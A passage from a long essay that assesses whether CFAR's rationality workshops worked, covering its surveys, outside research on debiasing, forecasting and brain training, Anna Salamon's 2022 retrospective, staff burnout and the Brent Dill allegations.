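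Keys had rejected that arrangement as too expensive, but it may have been feasible. Judging by how much conscientiousness scores varied in his data, a trial would have needed about 105 people in each group to finish both surveys to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.24. CFAR got 135 people to finish over nine workshops in 14 months, so it could have gathered enough in about two years. It would have lost goodwill and received fees a year late, at a time when it depended on them. CFAR also considered a cheaper option, surveying newsletter subscribers or applicants it had turned down, but decided against it.

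Self-efficacy and emotional stability rose in both studies, which is the best reason to think the workshops caused at least some of the change. The trial had far too few people, though it did have a proper control group, and the later study was large enough but had no control group. Both relied on self-report, but their other weaknesses differ, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone. They suggest that participants came away somewhat calmer and more confident.

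### The argument over standard tests

After 2015 CFAR reported mainly on careers. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a post that started a LessWrong discussion, expressed surprise at this but initially missed the 2015 study. It argued that asking people to recall how a workshop had changed their lives was less reliable than asking about their current lives, and that home-made measures made it impossible to compare CFAR with other programmes. It proposed testing every participant before and after the workshop on Raven's matrices and the "Big Five" personality traits, which include conscientiousness and emotional stability.

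Several readers were curious about Raven's matrices, but one replied that they would be an odd choice, since almost every attempt to raise intelligence by training had failed and CFAR's classes were not aimed at it. Keys agreed that someone could become brilliant at solving practical problems without improving on the matrices. The person who had proposed them pointed out that they at least test what people can do, and said that they personally scored better when calm. If a workshop made people less anxious, their scores might rise, but that would not mean they had become more intelligent. People also do better on the test the second time, so a control group would be needed.

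Keys valued the standard scales mainly as a "sanity check" that the workshop was doing something. They were little use for improving it, because the results arrived months late, were only loosely connected with what CFAR cared about, and could not show whether a particular class had worked. They were also too noisy to compare one workshop with the next. In his data from the 2015 study, about 15 people per workshop finished both surveys. With so few people, a new version of the course would have had to raise the gain in conscientiousness from 0.24 to nearly 0.7 to do significantly better than the old one.

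CFAR therefore had no measure that could guide its teaching from month to month, the problem Yudkowsky had identified in 2009. Its staff mostly relied on their own impressions and on participants' reactions. One reader in the same discussion suspected that even a good result on the Big Five would not have changed the staff's minds about anything, because they would have said it was not what they were trying to measure. If so, they could have dismissed a bad result for the same reason. Keys said that CFAR was still collecting such data and that he was analysing a couple of years' worth, but no report seems to have followed.

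Readers also argued about whether the effects were large. All of them are small by the usual convention, but one reader objected that half a standard deviation in a man's height is about two inches, and that millions of men would take a four-day course that added it. Another replied that the effects should be compared with what other programmes achieve. A gain of 0.24 in conscientiousness equals about eight years of ordinary maturing at the rate Keys cited, which would be remarkable for four days if the workshop caused it. A gain of 0.45 in how people describe their planning would matter much less if they described it more favourably but hadn't changed how they plan.

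### Accurate beliefs and better research

Neither study measured whether participants formed more accurate beliefs about difficult questions. CFAR had tried to measure something similar through interviews in 2012, but gave them up. In its 2013 appeal, CFAR said that its research in 2014 would cover epistemic rationality as well as competence, but only the bias questions in the next study covered epistemic rationality.

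A commenter on *Why CFAR?* had already suggested a suitable test, which was to measure how accurately people predict events, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had done with experts. CFAR could have asked participants and people on a waiting list for probabilities on the same fifty questions about the coming year, then compared their Brier scores. This would have tested judgement directly, and nobody could have improved their score by learning what CFAR liked to hear. But it would have only partly tested the ability CFAR most wanted, because questions that resolve within a year are easier to think about than whether a design for a very capable AI would be safe. Someone who predicts events well might still judge such designs poorly.

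In place of such a test, CFAR had its staff's impressions. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public Q&A, one staff member estimated that at least 95 percent of people at alumni reunions were good at remembering basic principles, such as not treating arguments as weapons for one's own side. The staff member thought science and engineering graduate students were noticeably worse at this. But alumni who return for a reunion are likely to be those who took to CFAR's ideas, and many had absorbed the same principles from LessWrong before attending a workshop.

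Ben Pace complained in the same session that CFAR had drifted from the goals of science towards those of a private business, which may create a lot of value but leaves little that others can check or build on. He wanted evidence beyond people's own reports of how much better they felt. A staff member replied that CFAR was trying to help create scientists more than to do science itself. Even if that was its role, CFAR would need to know whether its help made people better scientists.

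CFAR never measured research output in a way that could show whether its workshops improved it, and a randomised trial on alignment researchers was probably impossible at the time. Such a trial would have needed about 126 researchers, half of them untrained, to have a good chance of detecting even an effect of 0.5 standard deviations on the quality of their work. In 2019 CFAR counted only 66 researchers at the main organisations, and more than half of them had already attended a workshop.

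## What research outside CFAR shows about training people to think

Psychologists with no stake in CFAR have run the kind of controlled trial that CFAR mostly did not. When CFAR began in 2012, their results on reducing bias were discouraging. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) recounts that early courses reliably improved reasoning in specific areas, but the improvement often failed to carry over to new problems unless the course was long or people knew they were being tested. Exercises for raising intelligence looked more promising at the time. Since then, the results for bias training have become more encouraging and those for intelligence exercises less so.

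Psychologists call it "transfer" when training on one task improves performance on another. Near transfer is to tasks much like the trained one, and far transfer is to very different tasks. CFAR needed far transfer, because it had people practice on their own plans and habits and hoped they would then reason better about AI.

### An hour with a game

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for two experiments on whether a single session could make people less biased. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The first experiment covered three biases:

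- confirmation bias, which is seeking and favouring evidence that fits what one already believes
- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining behaviour by someone's character when their situation explains it better
- the bias blind spot, which is thinking oneself less biased than other people

The second covered anchoring, assuming that others think and feel as one does, and judging how likely something is by how typical it looks.

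In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased their own decisions were and practises on new problems with immediate feedback. The video explains the same biases, illustrates them with actors and suggests remedies, but gives viewers no practice or feedback.

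About 240 people finished the laboratory session in each experiment. They took one test beforehand, another straight afterwards and a third online two or three months later. The table shows how far their bias scores fell.

| | Straight afterwards | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
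| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

People who watched the video were better at recognising biases and telling them apart immediately afterwards, but the people who played the game gave less biased answers themselves. Recognising a bias and avoiding it are evidently somewhat different skills. This supports CFAR's decision to have people practise in a workshop instead of listening to a talk.

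The training also transferred somewhat to biases the game didn't cover. The researchers tested six forms of confirmation bias, three of which the game covered. Two months later, players had improved by 0.65 of a standard deviation on the forms it left out and by 0.24 on the forms it covered. It would be strange for lessons to work better on what they left out, so something else may have contributed, such as players taking more care when they were tested again.

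The experiments can't rule this out because every participant received some training. Participants were randomly assigned, so the results show that the game worked better than the video, but not how much either helped compared with no training. About a fifth of the participants skipped the last test. Some of the researchers had helped make the game, although an independent group checked their analysis of the data.

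### A test that nobody announced

The usual objection to such results is that people think carefully in a laboratory because they know they are taking a test about bias. Sellier and her co-authors avoided this problem in a study of graduate business students in Paris. The school offered the first game as free training in managerial decisions, and nearly everyone signed up. The students also had to solve a business case in a separate course with different teachers, and nobody told them the two were connected. Some happened to play the game before getting the case, and others were scheduled to play it afterwards.

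In the case, a motor-racing team must decide whether to enter a race on a cold day, when its engine might fail. The facts come from the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph shows the temperature at each past engine failure, with no clear pattern. A second graph shows the races without failures. Only a student who compares the two can see that failure is almost certain in the cold. The prize money makes racing look attractive, so a student who hopes to race has a reason to stop after the first graph.

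Among the 108 untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race, the worse choice, compared with 58.8 percent of the 182 trained ones. Trained students were therefore 19 percent less likely to race. The abstract that the journal now displays for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives that figure, but the article's text gives 29 percent, which doesn't match these rates. The training seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight, and most trained students still made the worse choice. With groups of this size, the true difference between them could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24 percentage points.

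In their written answers, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07 for untrained students) but not significantly more arguments against it. This suggests that the game helped by making them less inclined to build a case for the tempting option. Students who had played six or seven weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played within 11 days, though only 57 students had played that early.

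The main weakness is that students picked their own training sessions, so the more careful ones may have signed up for earlier dates. The trained group scored higher on a short test of whether people check an intuitive answer, which could be an effect of the game or a sign that the groups differed from the start. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score and for grades, and the effect remained. It also remained among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, when the choice of date should have mattered least. These checks make the result believable, but the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and a single case can't show that the students went on to make better decisions in their careers.

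Few other studies have tested whether training against cognitive bias lasts or carries over to other settings. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for experiments that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or that tested real behaviour in a different setting. They found 12 that measured bias after that delay, only one of which also tested behaviour elsewhere. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, often on the same few biases. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training helps people much in real life.

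### Fifty-four trials together

The newest meta-analysis is larger, and its average effect is well below what the game experiments suggest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. In the 41 trials that measured how often people committed a bias, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60 percent of untrained students.

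This is probably the best single figure for a planner to start from, but it may be too high. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, and there were some signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Most of the evidence also concerns the tasks the training targeted, and it is unclear how much students use the training outside the classroom.

In *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland press statement about the work, two of the researchers said that practice with quick, clear feedback worked better than explanation, that overconfidence was among the easier biases to reduce, and that covering several biases helped most. All of this is consistent with the game experiments. But *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account by members of the team on Behind the Paper, reports that confirmation bias hardly changed. The meta-analysis also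 found that the tendency to judge by typicality was hard to reduce, although the second game and video had their largest effects on that bias.

The lack of an untrained comparison group may explain part of the conflict, since it can inflate results, as it may have done in CFAR's 2015 study. The game may also work better than an ordinary class. Confirmation bias is the most important bias for alignment, because researchers can spend years on an approach before anyone finds out whether it works. The evidence on whether training reduces it is still divided.

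### Training forecasters

The best evidence that training can improve judgement about the real world comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, five university teams competed to predict political and economic events for the US intelligence agencies. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or none. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results from four years of questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

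The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average independent estimates, to revise forecasts by an appropriate amount when news arrived, and to watch for common biases. Later versions added quizzes and some political science.

The project could measure accuracy because every question had a deadline. It used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and runs from 0 to 2, whereas the simpler version runs from 0 to 1. If a forecaster answers ten questions with 90 percent confidence each time and gets eight right, each correct answer scores 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, and each wrong one scores 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. Her average is (8 × 0.02 + 2 × 1.62) / 10, or 0.34.

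Suppose training leads her to say 80 percent instead. Correct answers then score 0.08 and wrong ones 1.28, so her average falls to 0.32, an improvement of 6 percent. She improved only because she stopped overstating her confidence; she makes the same predictions and knows no more about Russia than before. If she had started at 95 percent, the same correction would have improved her score by 12 percent.

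The actual gains fell in this range:

| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Someone who answered "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.50. The gains were roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation between individual forecasters, which is a lot for an hour of training. Part of the improvement came from reduced overconfidence, as in the example. Trained forecasters also stayed more accurate than untrained ones throughout each nine-month tournament.

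This is stronger evidence than the racing case because assignment was random, the outcomes were real events, and the result held in four successive years, although some people took part in more than one. However, the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, and training may have affected who kept answering. The project had also designed the course to win a competition, so the trial could not show which lessons helped.

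The lesson on comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past cases, may be the one that mattered. In the final year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and their forecasts were more accurate when they had used a comparison class. Chang and colleagues illustrate the method with the American belief in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4 percent of the world's countries had nuclear weapons, 13 percent had nuclear, chemical or biological ones, and in the Middle East the figure was 17 percent. An analyst who started from any of these figures would have needed strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had such weapons.

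The tournaments also let us compare training directly with intelligence. Before the tournaments started, volunteers took Raven's matrices, a test of numeracy and a test of whether they checked intuitive answers. Both training and a combined score from the three tests predicted accuracy in all four years. After the first year, there was no sign that training helped more intelligent people more or less than others. An hour of lessons therefore improved the judgement of people at different levels of ability without making them more intelligent, which is close to what CFAR hoped to do over four and a half days.

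### Exercises for general ability

Brain training had the more ambitious aim of raising intelligence. Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, as in mental arithmetic. People with more of it tend to do better on intelligence tests, so enlarging it through practice might raise intelligence too. In a typical exercise, the *n*-back task, a person watches a stream of letters or shapes and responds whenever one matches the item *n* steps earlier. The program increases *n* as the person improves.

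Early studies reported that a few weeks of working memory practice raised scores on tests of reasoning, and a company began selling the exercises. *Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) explains why other researchers came to doubt this. Many studies had fewer than 50 participants. Many also compared trained people with a group that did nothing, so the trained people may simply have tried harder on the second test because they expected to do better. Researchers can address this by giving the comparison group a dummy exercise of the same length. In one meta-analysis of 87 studies, gains were smaller when the comparison group did a dummy exercise, and memory training did not seem to improve abilities unlike memory. Some other reviews found no difference between the two kinds of comparison.

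Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, drew the firmest conclusion. They estimated that cognitive training produces no far transfer overall, with little or no real difference between types of training, and attributed the apparent successes to sampling error and other statistical artefacts.

A more recent meta-analysis is slightly more encouraging. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies of healthy people and distinguished two types of exercise. In "span" training, people remember a list. In "updating" training, which includes *n*-back, they keep replacing what they remember. Updating training improved performance on span tasks by an average of only 0.18 standard deviations, and span training had no clear effect on updating tasks. On abilities outside working memory, including intelligence and mathematics, updating training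 had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations and span training had an effect of 0.01.

An effect of 0.12 would be just under two points on an IQ scale, and the average trained person would score higher than about 55 percent of untrained people. The true effect may be smaller, because the studies had to have a control group but that group didn't have to do a dummy exercise. The difference between the two types of training also fell just short of statistical significance. The result slightly weakens Gobet and Sala's conclusion that the effect is zero, but it is too weak to justify a programme for researchers.

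A strong correlation between two abilities doesn't mean that training one will improve the other. *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents*, published in 2025, confirmed that teenagers who do well at *n*-back also do well at algebra, but training them at *n*-back did not improve their algebra. One explanation is that people learn to use their existing memory more efficiently for that task, without gaining more of it. Similarly, good chess players and musicians are cleverer than average, but *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a review from 2017, found little evidence that lessons make people cleverer. Clever people are more likely to take up chess or music and do well.

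The exceptions are modest. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) reports on 89 children. The 29 who did six sessions of memory training improved at exact calculation but not at estimation. If larger trials confirm this, it would suggest that training improves other skills only if they use the same mental steps.

### What schooling does

School is the clearest case of teaching that raises scores on intelligence tests. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people from studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of clever children to stay in school longer. Some compared people born just before and just after the cutoff for a law that raised the school-leaving age. Each additional year of education added about one to five IQ points, depending on the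 method.

It is less certain that these points represent a rise in general ability. In 2015, Ritchie and two other colleagues studied Scots who had taken tests at 11 and again at about 70, and found that education was associated more with better scores on particular tests than with the ability common to all of them. Schools may teach many separate skills that the tests use. In any case, a school year is hundreds of hours of teaching, so a planner had no reason to expect a measurable rise in intelligence from a long weekend, and CFAR did not promise one.

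Some courses teach people to reason differently outside class, which is the more relevant finding for CFAR. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which students of statistics, and graduate students in fields such as psychology and medicine, became more likely to apply statistical thinking to everyday problems. These studies did not assign students to courses at random, so they are weaker evidence than the forecasting trial. But they suggest that far transfer is possible when people spend months or years learning rules that apply almost everywhere.

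### How far alignment resembles the trained tasks

The successful programmes all taught people to avoid a known mistake, on problems with known right answers. Experts need similar conditions to become reliable: clear feedback, frequent events, and a manageable number of causes. Weather forecasters have all three, and when they say there is a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. But this skill does not protect them from overconfidence about general knowledge, so people trained to judge one subject well may need new training for another.

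Some alignment work meets these conditions. A researcher who trains small AI models can write down what she expects from an experiment and find out within days whether she was right. She can also make the racing students' mistake, for example by studying only the deceptive answers a monitoring system caught and ignoring those it missed. An hour or two of the right practice might well make her less likely to do this. In theoretical work, a colleague can check a proof, as other mathematicians could with MIRI's work on logical induction.

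But nobody can check so quickly whether the theorem will help to control a very capable machine, or whether the small model was a good guide to a large one. Comparison classes also help less here. One researcher might compare advanced AI with earlier technologies, which people mostly learned to manage, and another with the arrival of a more capable species. They would start from very different probabilities, and the forecasting course gives no rule for choosing between the comparisons. Choosing a research direction is even harder to learn from, much like the career decisions that Behind the Paper mentions, where feedback arrives about twenty years too late.

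People who assess national risks such as pandemics, floods and wars may be the closest comparison. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, recruited more than half of those who did this work for one European country. The training took about 40 minutes and included a short lecture on biases, then the racing case as a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell in the 56 analysts who completed both tests, and by about as much in 116 master's students.

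Before the training, the analysts were less biased than the students on both general questions and questions about risk. The researchers had not predicted this, since expertise in one field usually doesn't carry over to others. The difference may mean that years of weighing poor evidence improve people's thinking more broadly, or that governments choose careful people for the job. Both groups remained noticeably biased after the training.

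The study suggests that experienced professionals can benefit from this kind of exercise even when their work concerns rare disasters. However, it had no untrained group, and the second test came straight after the lesson. More importantly, it measured answers to short test questions rather than the quality of the analysts' risk assessments. Those assessments would have been hard to score, because many of the disasters may not happen for decades, if ever. An alignment researcher's judgement about machines that do not yet exist is at least as hard to score.

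## Why CFAR's own people think it fell short

In *Comment reply*, a 2022 retrospective answering a LessWrong user's questions, Anna Salamon wrote that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with hard problems such as AI risk. CFAR lacked a good way to tell whether its teaching worked, and she came to think that this had shaped what it taught.

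Her main guess was that CFAR had run into the same trouble as many self-help movements. Teachers find it easy and rewarding to learn what students respond to and give them more of it. Working out what improves people's thinking is much harder, and teachers get little encouragement while they try.

Salamon called all this personal guesswork. She had not consulted most of the people involved in CFAR, and she wrote mainly about her own mistakes because that was less awkward than discussing other people's. Her colleagues might have listed different mistakes.

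### Changing the mind that has to judge the change

gjm had suggested that self-help organisations drift into untestable beliefs because it is hard to tell which methods work. Salamon agreed. Nobody she knew fully understood what the various parts of the mind are for, so people who rearrange them according to a theory can easily break something. She had heard from several adults who had decided as children never to get angry, for instance to avoid becoming like an angry parent, and had cut themselves off from their anger instead. Few adults would make that mistake, but they face harder questions of the same kind, such as whether to get rid of their reluctance to think about something painful.

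These errors are hard to correct because people have changed the judgement they would need to notice them. Suppose a researcher trains herself to stop dwelling on doubts about her project. She gets more done and reports that the technique works. But if the project is bad, those doubts were her best chance of finding out. Salamon thought changing one's social circle carries the same risk, presumably because friends often notice when something is wrong.

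CFAR's 2015 study could not have detected such a mistake, because it relied on what participants said about themselves. Someone who had learned to ignore a problem would have given the same answers as someone who had solved it. Only the surveys of participants' friends might have shown the difference.

### Mixed motives

Salamon also blamed what she called "impure" motives, meaning any aim other than helping a mind to be free and rational. Participants may want to learn techniques to look impressive or win a teacher's favour. Instructors may want influence, or want everyone else to share their blind spots so that nobody points them out. An organisation that looks for recruits with a certain kind of mind gives applicants a reason to fake one. She thought all of this could happen without anyone consciously intending it.

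Individuals could have mixed motives about changing themselves, too. Many people asked for help spending more hours on their current goals and shortening their slumps. Others wanted to convince themselves of things they "already knew". Salamon had become wary of such requests because she thought boredom and idle time often lead people to change their goals for the better. If she is right, some gains in the 2015 study are ambiguous. Participants felt like doing the task at hand for more of their working time than before, which is an improvement only if it was the right task.

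Her interest in AI had influenced CFAR even when it was officially neutral about causes. She explained in the comments that she had wanted Bayes's theorem in the curriculum partly because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI risk. Her interest in AI also affected whom she admitted and made her want to keep control of the organisation.

### How classes stayed in the curriculum

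CFAR kept a class if staff found it convincing, students liked it and seemed changed by it, and staff approved of the changes. But staff gave too little weight to whether the class had helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world.

To guard against this, Yudkowsky had once proposed that anyone who taught rationality should also do something else difficult, and that nobody should respect them more for their teaching than for what they had achieved in that other work. Salamon wished CFAR had tried harder to tie its teaching to outside work, but she thought most groups in its position would have struggled.

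One difficulty was that testing a technique on real problems is slow and unpredictable, and does not make the class more exciting. An instructor who starts out interested in such tests will gradually spend more time on work that skips them. If several people are developing classes, those who skip the tests will also tend to get more attention.

Salamon had hoped that participants' own goals would provide a test. But many wanted to do well in a career, get better at public speaking or improve a relationship, and in these areas they could often feel they were making progress by becoming more persuasive or by persuading themselves. She thought mathematics, programming and woodworking were better tests because they depend on understanding or building something, but few participants had goals like that.

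AI safety might also have provided a test, since some staff cared about it so much, but finding out whether anything had helped took too long. CFAR did learn something from its work with MIRI's researchers, but staff could much more often see whether a technique moved people towards careers in AI safety, made them admire CFAR or made them likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon believed responding to these signs had made her work worse. If so, CFAR's 2017 and 2019 career counts were a risky guide for improving its classes.

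One reader asked whether CFAR had ever imagined its own failure, as Murphyjitsu requires. Salamon replied that she wished they had, but could not remember doing much of it for their long-term goals. She said they had only considered what would happen if CFAR ran out of money or particular workshops failed. Another commenter knew of no sustained attempt by CFAR to create a standard test of rationality, and guessed that almost nobody there had read Stanovich's 2016 work on the subject.

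### Internal double crux and the case of "Bob"

Salamon's main example of a technique that went wrong was internal double crux, which she developed partly by thinking about how mathematically minded people read textbooks. They may accept a proof and still not see why the theorem has to be true, so they go back and forth between the proof and their intuition until the result seems obvious. Internal double crux turns this process into a deliberate conversation with oneself.

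Salamon took many people through a 90-minute version about AI risk. They asked themselves whether the risk was real, and whether words such as "AI" referred to anything definite. They compared what they believed in the abstract with what they actually expected to happen. For example, someone might find the argument for danger convincing, notice that they still expect to draw a pension in forty years, and ask what that expectation is based on. They continued until they reached a view they could accept without reservation. She hoped this view was more likely to be correct because it would draw on more of what they knew.

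She featured the exercise prominently in AIRCS and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. She had designed it to improve people's thinking, but in hindsight she believed she had promoted it largely because it often persuaded them to take AI risk seriously. The lawyer who objected to CFAR's new mission in 2016 had warned of this.

Salamon also used internal double crux with someone she calls "Bob", who had burned out badly while working directly on AI safety. After their session, Bob happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out, and he returned to the work. About a year later, he burned out badly again. Salamon had several similar stories about other people and other inner conflicts, which led her to believe that the technique often helped people convince themselves of something they already had a motive to believe. In her view, they were using verbal reasoning to overpower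 feelings that were sometimes right.

The comparison with mathematics may help explain this. A reader who has checked a proof knows the theorem is true, so only their intuition needs to change. But Bob had no proof that he could safely return to work, and his worry may have been better evidence than any argument he could put into words.

A participant who had learned internal double crux from CFAR was puzzled by Salamon's criticism. They remembered instructors telling them to be open to either outcome and to let the wordless side express itself in its own way, often through images. They rarely spent long looking for cruxes, because the answer was usually obvious once they had listened to both sides. They had learned to listen to such feelings from this class and the one on Focusing, and they doubted that most people had come away listening less.

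Bob's case cannot settle this, since he might have gone back and burned out again without the session. Recording how worried people were about AI before and after the 90-minute exercise would have been more informative. If the exercise helped people weigh both sides fairly, at least some should have ended up less worried, and CFAR should have been as pleased with those results as with the others. Salamon reports only that the exercise often persuaded people that the risk was serious.

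### Making AIRCS impressive

Salamon criticised the AIRCS workshops because she had tried to make them impressive. MIRI kept some of its research secret, so participants could not judge the work itself. She reasoned that they could instead judge whether MIRI might be good at research by seeing how well its staff and CFAR's could think. She told herself that she was showing people true evidence. In hindsight, she had reasoned backwards from wanting them to trust her and the organisations she worked with.

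This affected what she did at the workshops. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She gave opinions about alignment when she knew how to defend them, often by guessing what Yudkowsky would say. She often kept quiet about her own views if they might look foolish, or if they conflicted with MIRI's position and seemed likely to be wrong. She also chose classes partly to make the staff look competent.

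Salamon thought this kind of slight deception was fairly normal but had probably made real conversation harder. It also fell short of her written promise in 2016 that staff would give participants all the information they would want. Participants might have learned more about research from watching an experienced person ask a basic question, or disagree with Yudkowsky and turn out to be wrong, than from a polished performance.

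Another person who worked on AIRCS described a tension between the workshops' personal conversations and their role in MIRI's hiring process. About a quarter of the content was Circling, an exercise in which people talk about how they are experiencing each other in the moment. Staff could spend days in deeply personal conversations with someone, then decide quite quickly in a meeting that the person was not good enough. This staff member thought they had handled the tension well and knew of no participant they had exploited or treated badly.

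Sabien was more critical, and when CFAR announced redesigned workshops in 2025, he advised people not to attend. He alleged that some of the staff he had worked with did not reliably put participants' interests first and often had unstated aims of their own. He said he could not be more specific, but that the staff's conduct had not seemed to cause problems for at least 95 percent of participants. Salamon denied that CFAR had neglected its duty of care. She said that when she had an aim involving a particular participant, such as recruiting them, she generally told them.

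### Doubts treated as faults

gjm had also quoted a saying from the early essays, that every cause wants to be a cult, and suggested that self-help causes are especially vulnerable. Salamon agreed. In a group that believes certain people can fix others' psychological problems, members may start to treat anything that gets in the way of the cause as such a problem. People with power over someone's job or friendships can then put pressure on that person's private thoughts and feelings. A researcher who doubts the cause might get an offer of help with the doubt when what she needs is an answer to it.

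She added in the comments that CFAR had mostly treated rationality as an individual skill, although a large part of it is resisting group pressure. Some staff had argued for this second view, but she was unsure what to do about it. The techniques CFAR taught most widely, such as trigger-action plans and goal factoring, do little for someone whose friends and employer all believe the same thing.

Salamon did not want groups like CFAR to respond by becoming more conventional. She argued that universities and middle-class American culture also restrict people's thinking, and suspected that copying ordinary management and public relations had made CFAR worse. She thought the spirit of rationality had been stronger in the community from 2008 to 2010 than at CFAR in 2018, though she admitted she might be defensive about the comparison with cults.

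### The explanation Salamon left out

Salamon answered two of gjm's five hypotheses and added two of her own:

| Hypothesis | Salamon's response |
|---|---|
| Training cannot do much about whatever holds people back | Left out |
| Self-help causes are especially likely to turn into cults | Agreed |
| Individuals have many chances to behave badly and ruin things for everyone | Left out |
| Clients cannot easily tell good organisations from bad ones that put more effort into marketing | Left out |
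| It is hard to tell which methods work | Agreed |
| People have mixed motives for changing their own or others' minds | Proposed it herself |
| CFAR did not check its techniques enough against outside problems | Proposed it herself |

She said she was skipping hypotheses that seemed inapplicable or inaccurate, so she apparently rejected the first one, but she did not say why. Her own explanation is mainly about institutions and incentives, which implies that a better-run organisation could have achieved more. But if training cannot do much about what holds people back, even an excellent CFAR would have disappointed its founders.

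In the forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training made people measurably more accurate, which is evidence against the broadest version of this hypothesis. But the hypothesis could still be true of original research on a problem as unfamiliar as alignment, where nobody has run a comparable trial. Salamon's retrospective therefore gives little support to the argument that CFAR's record shows only biology can improve human thinking.

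### What people thought had worked

A commenter worried that readers would remember the essay as an account of how CFAR had failed, when the commenter thought it had got "quite far". Salamon agreed that CFAR had done some real good. She said that people at its workshops often "wake up" and become better able to reflect and choose, for about four days and often to a lesser extent for several months. She also said that CFAR had introduced many people who were glad to meet each other.

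She hoped CFAR had helped effective altruists keep caring about true beliefs as their movement grew quickly, though she was not certain its influence had been good. She also thought it had encouraged them to have feelings, opinions and hobbies instead of being an "EA-bot". Last, she listed the units she considered most helpful for thinking. Most of these benefits are personal or social, and a researcher could get all of them without doing better research. The clearest exception is Focusing for research.

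Others described larger benefits. One person said CFAR had permanently increased their sense of agency, but that they would be surprised if most participants had experienced the same. They compared CFAR to someone who fertilises the soil without deciding in advance what should grow, an approach that made its effects hard to measure. Another reader had avoided the workshops because they seemed "far too culty" but had used several techniques from the handbook for years. They called it the best self-help manual they had ever read, and said it had made them more efficient and possibly slightly happier but had changed nothing fundamental.

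Some commenters blamed CFAR's surroundings. One argued that teachers of rationality need quick feedback, and that AI safety offers even less of it than rationality training does. The same commenter thought the San Francisco Bay Area was full of people seeking influence and raising money by persuasion, so it probably needed rationality training but was a poor place to develop it. Salamon thought this had a big effect. Another commenter compared mixing rationality and AI safety to mixing oxygen and hydrogen. Salamon disagreed. In her experience, people could sometimes tell whether they were making progress on basic questions such as what intelligence is, and that work had improved the curriculum.

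A former CFAR employee suggested that CFAR might have had too few suitable people to train. The training may work only for people who already have certain qualities, but there may have been very few of them, and nobody knew exactly what those qualities were. The effects might also take ten years to appear, and participants who seemed to improve quickly might have misled the staff about what worked. Of all the replies, this one comes closest to the hypothesis that Salamon left out, because even a course with perfect incentives would achieve little if hardly anyone could benefit from it.

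Another reader thought CFAR might have been too selective. The ten best people out of 10,000 with some training might be better than ten staff had chosen in advance for intensive teaching. Whether they would be depends on how well staff could recognise talent, and CFAR's profiles of successful alumni provide no information about the people it never met.

### Burnout

The workshops were hard on CFAR's staff. By December 2019, 13 long-term employees had left, and five of them said burnout was a substantial reason, according to CFAR. Staff typically spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly every waking hour and sometimes stayed up late to fix a sudden problem. They had trouble finding enough time for the people they loved.

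Staff also had little time to learn or to get better at their jobs. This may partly explain why CFAR did not test its classes more carefully. Even if Salamon's account of incentives is entirely correct, an exhausted staff would still have put off checks whose results might not arrive for a year.

CFAR was considering working in three-month sprints, with a month between them for rest, study and personal projects. A commenter suggested that it just needed more people to handle event logistics. A former employee, who had taken over from a burned-out colleague and left fairly burned out in 2018, replied that a shortage of logistics staff had little to do with the problem.

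### The allegations against Brent Dill

In September 2018, three posts on Medium accused Brent Dill, a member of the Berkeley rationalist community, of abuse. CFAR published a detailed account of its part in the affair in 2019. It considered the allegations credible and said it believed Dill had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. *Brent Dill* (Defender, 2026), a pseudonymous defence, disputes the public account and asserts that everyone close to the matter accepts Dill's version. Defender also writes that nobody who knows the full story is willing to support it publicly, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

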